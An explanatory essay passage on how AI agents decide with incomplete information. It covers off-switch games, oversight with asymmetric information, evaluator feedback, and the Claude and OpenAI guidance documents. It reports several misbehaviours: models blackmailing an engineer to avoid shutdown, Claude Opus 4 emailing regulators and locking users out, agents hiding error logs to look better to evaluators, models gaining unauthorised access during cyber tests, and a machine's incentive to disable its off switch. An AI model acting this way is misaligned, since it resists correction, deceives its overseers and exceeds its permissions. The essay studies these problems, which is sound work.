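The puzzles are artificial, and Zhang drafted them with help from a Claude model, but agents face similar choices. In FIDES, a planner that opens an untrusted email loses permission to take consequential actions for the user. An examiner who looks at the suspect's print first can no longer analyse the trace without knowing what to look for. Both have good reason to do everything they can before looking.

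### When hiding information helps

Restricting what a decision-maker sees is likely to help if the hidden information is irrelevant to the question, or if the decision-maker would misuse it and someone else can restore it when needed. The login token at PocketOS meets the first condition, because the agent's routine job didn't require it. Summer Yue's instruction to wait for approval meets neither. It applied to every deletion the agent considered, and the agent had followed it until the instruction was lost. Yue could have repeated it, but she didn't know the agent no longer had it.

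The likelihood of misuse alone doesn't justify hiding information from an agent permanently, because a hostile email may also contain the bill that the user wants paid. A person or model has to release the useful part. The quarantined model does this in CaMeL, and the user does it in PRUDENTIA. Both are less able to judge what to release than a forensic case manager, because the hostile text may mislead the model and the user may not have read the email.

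## The off-switch game when the machine and the human see different things

Many of the remedies so far depend on an agent stopping to ask a person. The off-switch game is a small mathematical model of when a machine has a reason to do that. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues designed it in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) to study what would make a machine let a human decide whether to shut it down. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it can't achieve the goal afterwards.

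### Why an uncertain machine lets the human decide

The machine is considering an action, such as deleting a storage volume. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the machine off. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The machine and the human have the same payoff, but only the human knows U.

Suppose the machine thinks that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Its three choices then have these expected values:

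```
act         =  0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10  =  2
switch off  =  0
defer       =  0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0   =  6
```

The human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring beats acting by 4, the average harm the human prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a human who always chooses correctly is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the machine is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. This is Good's inequality again, with the human's decision as the observation.

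A machine that is certain of U gains nothing by deferring. If it knows the action is worth +10, acting yields 10, and deferring yields the same only if the human never makes mistakes. A human who wrongly refused one time in 20 would reduce the value of deferring to 9.5.

The uncertain machine can tolerate a much less reliable human. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε, deferring yields 6 − 10ε, which is more than 2 when ε is below 0.4, the machine's own chance of being wrong if it acts. So when the stakes are equal, the machine should defer to anyone less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. They assumed particular shapes for the machine's uncertainty and the human's errors. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017)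 calls those assumptions unrealistic and solves the game without them, showing that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

The human may also know facts that the machine doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention in a footnote that a machine that knew its user's preferences perfectly could still do something the user knows to be disastrous, if it lacked a key fact. The agent with half an access log is in that position. Their off-switch game doesn't cover the opposite case, where the machine knows something the human doesn't.

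### Deleting files without asking

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give each side its own partial view. In their main example, a user wants to delete some files with the machine's help. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The machine has obtained some code for the job, which is either legacy code that works on 1.0 or modern code that works on 2.0. The user knows only the version, and the machine knows only the type of code. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both of them:

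| | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

A crash is worth −5, a milder failure that leaves the files where they are is worth −1, and not running the code is worth 0.

If the machine always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. Running unknown code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so the user refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so the user agrees. The average payoff over all four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

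The user answers correctly about modern code but wrongly about legacy code, refusing it on 1.0, where it would have worked, and accepting it on 2.0, where it fails. When the machine has legacy code, asking is therefore worth −0.5 on average, while running the code at once is worth +1. If the machine doesn't tell the user about the code, its best plan is to run legacy code without asking and ask about modern code.

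| Plan | Average payoff |
| --- | --- |
| The machine decides alone | 0.5 |
| The machine always asks | 1 |
| The machine runs legacy code at once and asks about modern code | 1.75 |
| The machine says which code it has, then asks | 2 |

In this example the machine and the user share a goal and the user reasons perfectly, yet the machine does best by bypassing the user half the time. The drawback is the failed deletion on version 2.0, which a fully informed user would have refused.

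Garber and colleagues also prove that if the human knows everything relevant that the machine knows, the machine can always defer without loss. The machine never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the human knows. When each knows something relevant that the other doesn't, deferring can be worse than acting because the human would decide without a fact that the machine has.

### More communication can mean less asking

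Giving either side better information or letting them exchange more messages never lowers the best payoff they can achieve together, since they can ignore what they don't need. But Garber and colleagues show that the same changes can make the machine ask less often.

In the example about messages, the machine sees which of three situations it is in, two of them rare and one common. The human sees one of four other facts, and whether the action is good depends on both the situation and the fact. The machine may be able to attach a message from a short list to its question.

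| Messages to choose from | When the machine asks | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Always | 7.5 |
| Two | Only in the two rare situations | 9.75 |
| Three | Always | 10.25 |

Two messages can't identify three situations, so the machine uses them to tell the human which rare situation it is in and acts alone in the common one. If each rare situation occurs 5% of the time, adding the two messages takes the machine from always asking the human to asking 10% of the time. With three messages, the machine can tell the human everything it knows and leave every decision to them.

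The published example is flawed because asking less only ties for the best plan. With two messages, the machine could also ask every time, using one message for one rare situation and the other for the remaining two, and still average 9.75. Raising one of the payoffs in the common situation by half breaks the tie in favour of asking less, so the conclusion still holds.

Many approval prompts resemble the middle row, with room for only a command and a few words of explanation. The results suggest that designers who want an agent to ask should let it share everything relevant it has seen, though a person may not have time to read it all.

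### When the agent's own view is restricted

An agent that knows less does not necessarily ask more. Garber and colleagues show this with an example in which a machine fixes bugs for a programmer but sometimes introduces new ones. The programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and only the programmer knows which. The machine sees how many bugs there are, and each possible number is equally likely.

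| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

A machine that can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs should fix them without asking when there are many, because that benefits both novice and expert programmers. When there are few or some, it should ask first. A novice will then agree and an expert will refuse, so no harmful action goes through.

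Now suppose a designer restricts the machine's view so it can tell only whether there are few bugs or more than a few. The machine should ask only when there are few. If it asked every time, experts wouldn't know how many bugs there were and would refuse even when there were many. But because it acts without asking whenever there are more than a few, it sometimes changes an expert's code when it shouldn't.

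With the same payoffs, a machine that can't see the number of bugs at all should always ask, because it has no information that the programmer lacks.

| What the machine sees | How often it asks | How often it does harm | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few, some or many bugs | 2 in 3 | Never | 1.83 |
| Few or more than a few | 1 in 3 | 1 in 6 | 1.67 |
| Nothing | Always | Never | 1.50 |

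The payoff falls steadily as the machine sees less, but harm occurs only with the intermediate view. If the user has read the email, a planner that sees nothing of the mailbox, like CaMeL's, resembles the last row and loses little by leaving decisions to the user. The FIDES planner that changed a password after seeing only part of the payment records is closer to the middle row, because it had enough information to favor an action but too little to judge it reliably.

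Garber and colleagues' single constructed example shows that this can happen, but they leave open how often real situations resemble it. The mathematics also describes machines that choose the best available plan, but language models often don't act on their stated beliefs, so a real agent might ask too often or too rarely in any of the three rows.

These machines all take into account that their view is limited. An agent that doesn't, like the one with half an access log, may be too confident to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective, so making an agent doubt everything isn't a good solution.

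### When the human doesn't take the question as a warning

Garber and colleagues also consider a human who infers nothing from the machine's decision to ask. Giving such a human better information can even lower the joint payoff, because the human's decisions no longer fit with what the machine knows.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) shows how this can lead to an accident. A warehouse robot is about to take an item from a high shelf at speed. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance the job is dangerous. A safe retrieval is worth 430 on average and a dangerous one −840, so the operator expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and would let the robot proceed.

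The robot's sensors show that a shelf bracket is about to give way. The robot and the operator lose 100 if the robot asks, and the robot predicts that the operator would say yes anyway, so it goes ahead without asking. If the two had agreed beforehand that the robot would ask only when it had found a danger, the operator would have known from the question to stop the job. They would have lost 100 instead of 840.

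The operator in this example would intervene only if they thought the chance of danger was above about 34%, so even a slightly more worried operator would have prevented the accident. The result also depends on the robot having so few options, since in the original game it could have avoided the accident by switching itself off. An agent that can write "the bracket is about to give way" may not need a prior agreement, as long as the operator believes the message.

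Over repeated jobs the operator would learn, but possibly from accidents. A dangerous retrieval in Tong's example visibly goes wrong nine times in ten, so one or two accidents would usually be enough. The operator could also learn from the robot's questions if the robot asked only about real dangers. Tong suggests keeping questions rare so that they remain informative. Kolluri and colleagues' concern that people click through frequent prompts supports this, because users have little reason to treat any one question as a warning when the agent asks about everything.

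### If the machine doesn't share the human's goals

In all of these games the machine and the human share the same payoff. If the machine's payoff from the action were +10 regardless of what the human thought, acting in the first example would give it 10, while deferring would give it only 6 on average, because the human would refuse four times in ten. It would then have a reason to disable the switch, and making it uncertain about the human's wishes wouldn't remove that reason.

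Even a machine that shares the human's goals has less reason to defer as it learns more about those goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another gap: in their model, the human is the machine's only source of information. With other sources, the machine might disable the switch, learn what it needed elsewhere, and then decide for itself.

Garber and colleagues add that a payoff function may not capture everything the human cares about, such as keeping control for its own sake. The user might therefore not choose the plan that scored 1.75 in the file example.

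Nayebi (2025) replies to Garber and colleagues in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* with an agent that always waits for the human, whatever each side can see. The agent has five goals, in order of priority: waiting for the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding lasting side effects, and doing the task. The goals are weighted so that no gain in the task can make up for a failure to wait.

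In the file example, this agent would average 1 if it could only ask, which is 0.75 less than the best plan. If it could also tell the human which code it had, it would average 2. Always deferring doesn't lower the average here as long as the agent can share what it knows. For irreversible actions, asking and sharing seems better than calculating when to skip the question, since an agent with a wrong picture of its situation will also get that calculation wrong.

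Nayebi proves that an agent can always defer to the human and still do more harm than good, because the human may approve harmful actions. To rule this out, Nayebi assumes that the human is vigilant, switching the agent off whenever the available evidence favours stopping, and that stopping the task is not itself harmful on average. Alexey Grigorev, who mistakenly approved the command that deleted his database, wouldn't have met the first condition. The proof also assumes that developers can train the five parts accurately enough, which remains a hard problem.

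Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, tried to train deference instead of deriving it from uncertainty about what the human wants. At each step the machine chooses whether to act or ask, while the human chooses whether to trust it or check. Both lose points for safety violations and for the effort of asking and checking. The researchers trained two 30-billion-parameter language models, one in each role, on simulated tasks with vague instructions, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The models learned to ask and check at risky points, and safety violations fell. A language model played the human, so it is unclear how well this would work with people.

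### Evaluators who see only part of the work

Developers can't assume that a machine shares their goals, because training has to produce those goals. A common training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare examples of a model's behaviour and training makes the behaviour they prefer more likely. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when those people see only part of what the model did.

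They prove that such feedback can go wrong in two ways, which they define by comparing the trained model with the best possible one. Deceptive inflation means evaluators overestimate the trained model's results more than the best model's, and its behaviour looks better to them overall. Overjustification means evaluators underestimate its results less than the best model's, but the results are worse because the model gives up real value to make a good impression. If training on this feedback leads a model to behaviour that isn't the best, the model must show at least one of the two. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

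In their example of deceptive inflation, an agent installs a graphics driver and then a program called CUDA, while the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. If CUDA then fails to install, the log looks the same as if the agent had never tried.

Suppose the second installation works half the time. The whole job is worth 11 if it succeeds, −4 if it visibly fails and −5 if it fails and the agent hides the error. Stopping after installing the driver is worth 1. An evaluator who sees no message about CUDA thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure, so they value that log at 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4.

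| Behaviour | True average value | Value as the evaluator sees it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Try to install CUDA and show any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try to install CUDA and hide any error | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Feedback from this evaluator trains the agent to hide errors. In this set-up, honest reporting would be the better strategy for the agent only if the evaluator were more than 83% sure that a log showing no errors concealed a failure. Few people would be that suspicious of such a log.

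In the example of overjustification, an agent installs NumPy, a Python library that adds nothing to the log when it installs successfully. The agent can turn on a detailed log that the user would rather not read. Suppose success is worth 5, failure is worth −1 and the detailed log subtracts 1, again with even odds of success. The quiet installation is worth 2 on average and the detailed one 1.5. But if the evaluator thinks there is only a 10% chance that a silent log means success, the quiet installation looks worth −0.25, so training favours the detailed one and the agent wastes the user's time proving that it did its job.

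An evaluator who is too quick to trust a log that reports no errors encourages the agent to hide errors. Too much distrust of such logs encourages the agent to add needless detail. An agent that learned to hide errors would also undermine the off switch, because a person deciding whether to stop it would be relying on a log that leaves them out.

Lang and colleagues assume that evaluators assign definite probabilities to what they can't see and choose according to them, apart from some random error. Real evaluators are less consistent, so the exact thresholds matter less than the direction of the effect. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) describe a similar case from an early experiment. People watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes rewarded it for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball.

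If developers know what evaluators believe, they can correct for it. When an evaluator praises the hand because it seems to have grasped the ball, the training software could attribute the praise to grasping instead of to what the hand actually did. Lang and colleagues tested this kind of correction in four small simulations where ordinary training had chosen the wrong behaviour. Training with the correction found the best behaviour in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors because the feedback didn't contain enough information to show that evaluators disliked this.

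Writing down what an evaluator believes about every possible sequence of events is impractical for real tasks. Lang and Forré therefore suggest describing beliefs in terms of broad features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball, and using a large AI model to estimate them, but they haven't tested this. When the evaluator is missing only an error message, it is much simpler to record errors somewhere the agent can't edit and show them to the evaluator.

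## Written guidance to an AI model about how little it can see: Claude's constitution

The machines in the off-switch game defer when they calculate that deferring is better. A developer can also tell a model in writing that it sees only part of any situation and should act accordingly. Anthropic does this in Claude's constitution, a document published in January 2026 about how its Claude models should act and why. Anthropic also trains the models with it, so the guidance can influence an agent even if it isn't repeated in the prompt.

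### Claude Opus 4 at a drug company

Part of the background is how an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, behaved in tests that Anthropic reported in the model's system card in May 2025. In one test, the model was an assistant at a simulated drug company, with instructions to act boldly in service of its values. A user asked it a simple, loosely related question. The model found documents showing that executives planned to hide 55 serious adverse events from the US drug regulator. Before the user could step in, it emailed the regulator and a government fraud hotline, copying the financial regulator and the news organisation ProPublica. In similar tests, it locked users out of their systems.

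Anthropic thought that such whistleblowing might be appropriate in principle, but warned that it could go wrong if users gave an agent incomplete or misleading information and encouraged it to take initiative. A memo that seems to prove fraud could be a forgery, or a proposal that the company's lawyers have already rejected, and if the agent has emailed a regulator about it, nobody can recall the email.

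Anthropic also ran a classifier on 414 test transcripts to count surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly asked for. It found 58 cases for Opus 4, 45 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 42 for Sonnet 3.5 and 36 for Sonnet 4. The gap between Opus 4 and the two older models is small enough to be due to chance, though Opus 4's actions were often more extreme.

The system card also describes how missing context affected the model during training. The training data included about 150,000 transcripts from an earlier experiment with a fictional company, but not the instructions that explained the fiction. An early version of Opus 4 learned to make up the missing instructions. In reply to a greeting, it reasoned that it had orders to put the interests of "Jones Foods" first, although nobody had mentioned the company. Further training removed most, but not all, of this behaviour.

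### Anthropic's reasons for caution

Anthropic argues in the constitution that Claude is in a different position from an employee who finds the same evidence. Claude often has little context, so it may not know of a legitimate explanation or that someone else is already dealing with the problem. It often can't verify what people tell it or consult a trusted colleague before acting. People also deceive it deliberately. And because many copies of the model run at once, they can all make the same mistake.

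Anthropic therefore wants Claude to strongly favour conventional, expected behaviour. If Claude objects to a task, it can raise its concerns, suggest an alternative, ask for authorisation or decline. It should not take drastic action on its own. For now, Anthropic also wants it to rule out almost entirely reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission.

The risk of deception would grow if people knew that an agent reported apparent fraud, because anyone who wanted a rival investigated could plant a forged memo where the rival's agent would read it. They would have no reason to try this if the agent never reported. A person might also face such a decision only once in a career, while many copies of Claude could face it. If they found apparent proof of fraud in 10,000 conversations and were right 99% of the time, they would still report 100 innocent parties.

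Most of the accidents described so far involved an ordinary deletion rather than a dramatic intervention, and the constitution covers ordinary deletions too. Anthropic advises Claude to keep working productively on long jobs where it can, but to be especially careful about destructive actions, because pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before one.

### What a general warning is worth

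Guidance like this tells an agent that it is probably missing something, but not what. Even so, it could be enough to change the decision about the storage volume. An agent that takes its access log to be complete deletes the volume. Suppose the guidance makes the agent allow a 1% chance that the log leaves out the data centre where a live volume would show activity. The chance of seeing an empty log if the volume is live is then

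P(empty log | live) = 0.99 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.015

This is about three times the earlier figure of 0.005. The probability that the volume is live rises from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 6,600. With the earlier costs, asking is worthwhile when that probability is above 1 in 10,000, so the agent should now ask.

The drawback is that it also asks when the log is complete. Asking is 0.05 worse than deleting when the log is complete, but 9.9 better when it is incomplete, so the extra doubt is a net benefit if more than about one log in 200 is incomplete. A notice about the specific gap would avoid the needless questions, but someone would have to know about the gap to write it.

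This is a good argument for general guidance when asking takes little effort and a mistake can't be undone. But it assumes that the agent's doubt will affect its decision. Models often act against their own stated beliefs, and an agent could note its limited context in its report and still delete the volume.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the equivalent document for its own models, puts less emphasis on what a model can't see and more on the harm its actions could do. When an agent is unsure what the user wants, it should try to minimise the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. It should ask before any potentially harmful action if an instruction doesn't seem to fit the user's aims, if the user may have made a mistake, or if the instruction's source is unclear.

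One of OpenAI's examples closely resembles Summer Yue's request. A user asks for help deleting old promotional email and unsubscribing from newsletters. OpenAI recommends that the model offer to show the user a list of newsletters first, and to archive the promotional messages instead of deleting them. Archiving is useful for an agent with a limited view because it makes a wrong guess easy to reverse. OpenAI also recommends backups and trial runs before irreversible steps.

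For longer jobs, OpenAI wants the agent and the user to agree on a scope, which sets out what the agent may do, what it may spend and when it must stop for approval. The agent may not go beyond the scope even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest. OpenAI also wants the scope recorded in a structured form that software can check and enforce. Such a record could still stop an agent whose summary had dropped the user's instructions. That would be useful in ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT cuts very long conversations and that users may not know which parts the model still sees.

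OpenAI also tells its models not to report wrongdoing on their own, but for a different reason. Anthropic's argument is mostly about Claude's judgment and circumstances, so it could weaken as models improve or get more information. OpenAI says a model should have no goals beyond those in its instructions, and it explicitly rules out enforcing the law as a goal, so better information wouldn't change its position.

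Neither company wants an agent that asks about everything. OpenAI tells its models to avoid trivial questions and shares Kolluri and colleagues' concern about users who click through frequent prompts. In a later explanation of the Model Spec, OpenAI says it expects agents to fill in details on their own while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. The deletion at PocketOS shows how hard it can be to do both. There, the agent apparently filled in a detail by assuming that the volume belonged to the test system.

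### Training on the constitution

OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. The most detailed evidence on whether such documents change behaviour comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which used fictional dilemmas where a model can get its way by doing something clearly wrong. In one, an agent learns from company emails that it is about to be shut down and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair.

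The researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In tests with a smaller Claude model, the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

They also compared ways of teaching Claude Sonnet 4 to behave well. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

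| Training added | Misbehaved (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22 |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15 |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | 3 |
| Examples of an AI advising people on their own ethical dilemmas | About 0–1 |

The advice examples worked best even though they were the least like the test and used only a tenth as much text as the first set. This result supports Anthropic's decision to give reasons in the constitution instead of a list of rules.

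The researchers produced the examples in the third row by giving the model extra instructions, then removing them before training on its replies. The most effective set told it to acknowledge uncertainty about the right course of action, work openly within the rules and leave final decisions to people. The trained model then behaved more as if it still had those instructions. Something similar seems to have happened by accident with Opus 4, which learned to fill in the instructions missing from its training transcripts.

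These results provide little evidence about mistakes caused by missing information, because blackmail is wrong whatever the agent can't see. An agent could stop blackmailing people and still delete a live database that it took for a test copy. Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic has applied their methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data ran on Opus 4.6. This accident shows that the training was not enough to make the agent check before deleting the data, though a single case can't show how often this happens.

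The training's effect may also depend on the model's name. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI another name. The researchers suspect that the model then reverts to behaving like AI characters in fiction. Companies often give their agents other names, so tests that use the name "Claude" could overstate how well those agents behave.

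### Results from newer models

Newer models have done better on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, in which AI auditors put a model through many simulated situations. Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on this audit. But in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

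The reason was a series of incidents during cybersecurity tests. In three of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a configuration mistake in an outside company's test environment let them reach the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames both poor operational security and the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic and OpenAI both tell their models to act as if the consequences may be real even when they suspect a test, but this guidance evidently didn't prevent the harm in these incidents. However, the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, so the incidents are a poor guide to how often customers' agents would do the same.

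A model's suspicion that it is being tested also makes good results harder to interpret. Anthropic's researchers looked inside Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs that it was treating a situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that they found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5, but gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. If suspicion of a test makes the model more careful, the audit overstates how careful it will be in real use.

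Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, is more pessimistic about this kind of training. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The blackmail results are compatible with this view. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5. Training can generalise, but a good score on a test for one kind of misconduct is weak evidence about other kinds.

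It is still unclear whether the constitution's passage on limited context makes agents more careful with incomplete records. A developer could test this by training two versions of a model, one with the passage and one without it, and giving both the same tasks with a decisive fact missing. There is better evidence that instructions in the prompt help. In Mohammadi's pilot, one added sentence stopped Claude Haiku from making unsupported claims about topics that its material didn't cover. But that sentence was about a particular set of documents, and it was in the prompt when the model answered.

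### When there is no innocent explanation

However, a model taught to expect an innocent explanation may help people do harm. OpenAI tells its models to assume positive intent when a request is ambiguous, and anyone can make a harmful request look ambiguous.

In one of Kutasov and colleagues' transcripts, the model, after training, considers blackmailing the engineer and decides against it. It reasons that the shutdown is legitimate because the emails show that the chief executive approved it and that the security team was briefed. This decision was right, and it was safe even if the emails were false, because the model only had to not interfere. An agent that accepted similar emails as authority to delete a database would be taking a much bigger risk.

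Limited context is a good reason not to intervene, but a much weaker reason to help. Suppose helping with a crime does 10 units of harm, and helping with honest work does 1 unit of good. Declining is then better than helping if the chance of a crime is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. Suppose also that reporting the user would prevent another 10 units of harm if the suspicion is right, but cause 50 units if it is wrong. Reporting is then worthwhile only if the chance of a crime is above about 83%. Between those two thresholds, the agent should decline without reporting anyone.

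To allow for how little Claude can see, Anthropic suggests in the constitution that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would be best across all of them. For the most dangerous requests, that means refusing even if almost everyone who asks is honest.

A model can only weigh the risks it can see. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had kept a Claude model from seeing the purpose of its tasks. Making the model more suspicious would be of limited help, because it would also refuse honest users whose requests look the same. Someone who can see more than the model does therefore has to look for such misuse. OpenAI, for example, uses automated monitoring to detect possible violations of its policies, and after human review it may refer cases to the police if they involve an imminent threat of serious physical harm.

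## Telling an agent what was withheld

Anthropic's constitution can only warn Claude in general terms that it may be missing something. Software that deliberately removes text could give a much more specific warning. For instance, a mail filter has the blocked message and the rule it broke, so it could attach a short notice for the agent. The notice's usefulness depends heavily on whether the agent also knows why the filter withheld the message.

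### One missing email

Suppose an agent is about to pay a supplier's invoice and checks the mailbox for further email about it. There is a 10% chance that someone has sent a warning, for example that the bank details are forged, a 50% chance of a routine message, and a 40% chance of no further email. Because payment warnings look a lot like fraudsters' messages, the security filter withholds 90% of warnings but 5% of routine messages.

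The agent sees no further email. This can happen in three ways:

```
warning sent and withheld   =  0.1 × 0.90  =  0.090
routine sent and withheld   =  0.5 × 0.05  =  0.025
no further email exists     =                 0.400
```

An agent that doesn't know about the filter assumes that no email exists and puts the chance of a warning at 0. An agent that knows the filter's rates puts it at 0.09/0.515, or about 17%. If the agent also receives a notice that the filter withheld a message, it can rule out the possibility that no email exists, and the chance rises to 0.09/0.115, or about 78%.

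Suppose asking the user carries a penalty of 1 and paying despite a warning carries a penalty of 20, so the agent should ask when the chance of a warning is above 5%. The table shows what happens on average over 1,000 payments.

| What the agent has | Questions about missing mail | Invoices paid despite a withheld warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No knowledge of the filter | 0 | 90 |
| The filter's rates | 515 | 0 |
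| The filter's rates and a notice for every withheld message | 115 | 0 |

Knowing about the filter is enough to prevent the harm here. The notices also prevent 400 needless questions, because when the agent sees no notice, it knows there was no email to withhold.

### Why the reason matters

Suppose instead that a faulty mail server loses messages at random, and the agent is told that one message is missing. That message is as likely to be a warning as any other, so the chance is 0.1/0.6, or about 17%. (This is close to the figure for an agent with no notice only by coincidence.) The chance is therefore 17% or 78% depending on why the message is missing.

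If nobody is available to ask, this difference can change what the agent should do. Suppose holding the payment costs 10 and paying despite a warning costs 20. The agent should then hold the payment if the chance of a warning is above 50%, so it should pay if the server lost the message and hold if the filter withheld it.

The agent needs only one fact about the filter to get this right:

odds of a warning, given a notice = (0.1/0.5) × (share of warnings withheld / share of routine mail withheld)

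The last ratio is 0.90/0.05 = 18, which gives odds of 3.6 to 1. An engineer could estimate the ratio by running the filter on old mail that people have already sorted, and include it in the notice.

Statisticians have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly because people skip survey questions. They call data missing completely at random if the gaps have nothing to do with any of the data, as with the faulty server. Data are, somewhat misleadingly, called missing at random if the gaps depend only on things the analyst can see, as they would if a filter blocked all mail sent at weekends and the agent could see the dates. Data are missing not at random if the gaps depend on the missing values themselves, as with the security filter, which withholds messages because of what they contain.

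Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, study a more general case, in which someone receives a message that reveals only that the world is in one of several states. The obvious update, discarding the other states and rescaling the remaining probabilities, gives the right answer only if the chance of receiving that message is the same in every state it leaves open. This condition is called coarsening at random.

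One of Grünwald and Halpern's examples is a puzzle about three prisoners, a, b and c, two of whom will die. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the others who will die, and the jailer names b. If a simply discards the state in which b survives, his own chance of survival seems to rise from 1/3 to 1/2. But the jailer has to name b if c is the survivor, whereas he can name either b or c if a is the survivor. If he picks between them at random, a's chance stays at 1/3. Grünwald and Halpern show that no policy the jailer could follow would make the simple calculation right for both of his possible answers.

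The email example has the same structure. Without notices, an empty search result leaves all three states open. If no email exists, the result is always empty, so the condition holds only if the filter withholds every message. With a notice, only two states remain, and the condition holds if the filter withholds warnings and routine mail at the same rate. A notice makes the simple calculation possible, but that calculation is still wrong if the filter targets warnings.

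An agent usually can't tell from its filtered mailbox that the filter is selective, because it would need outside knowledge, such as how often suppliers really send warnings. Grünwald and Halpern discuss a theorem by Gill, van der Laan and Robins that any pattern of observations is compatible with coarsening at random. Someone who can see the withheld mail therefore has to tell the agent about the filter. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes rules for cases where the simple calculation fails and the right one isn't practical. But if the agent knows nothing about the ratio, the chance of a warning could be almost anything, and the agent should probably ask.

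### What people do with missing information

Economists have a theory, dating back to a 1981 paper by Paul Milgrom, of how people should respond when someone withholds information. Suppose a product's quality is between 1 and 5, with each level equally likely, and the seller can either prove the quality or keep quiet. If all sellers kept quiet, buyers would assume an average quality of 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would do better to reveal it. The average among the silent sellers would then be 2, so those with a 3 would reveal it too, and then those with a 2. In the end only sellers with a 1 keep quiet, so buyers should assume the lowest quality when a seller doesn't reveal it.

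Experiments only partly support this prediction. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found that senders revealed good information and withheld bad information, as the theory predicts. But many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' actions accurately on average, and the more bad news they expected to get away with hiding, the more they hid. A VoxEU article on this kind of research argues that policymakers should help customers interpret silence.

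Milgrom's argument applies when whoever withholds information wants to look good. Online sellers do, so if most sellers' pages give a delivery date and one doesn't, a shopping agent should assume that seller will deliver late. The argument doesn't apply directly to a security filter, which has no such motive.

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested how people respond to missing information when nobody is trying to deceive them. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating the average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the numbers on the side of 100 they had guessed, and few or none from the other side. Participants had to answer questions about this procedure correctly before they could start.

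In one task, participants who had guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, and the possible numbers below 100 average 70, so the best estimate was (520 + 140)/6 = 110. Averaging only the visible numbers gives 130. The median answer was 120. A control group saw "70" in place of each missing number, and its median answer was 110.

Most participants who answered consistently either fully allowed for the missing numbers or ignored them. Enke ran several variations to find out why. When the computer chose the missing numbers at random, so that there was no bias to correct, many participants still averaged only the numbers they could see. Participants also ignored the missing numbers more often when the visible ones were harder to add up, although the missing ones were just as easy to work out. Both results suggest that the people who ignored the missing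 numbers didn't think of them.

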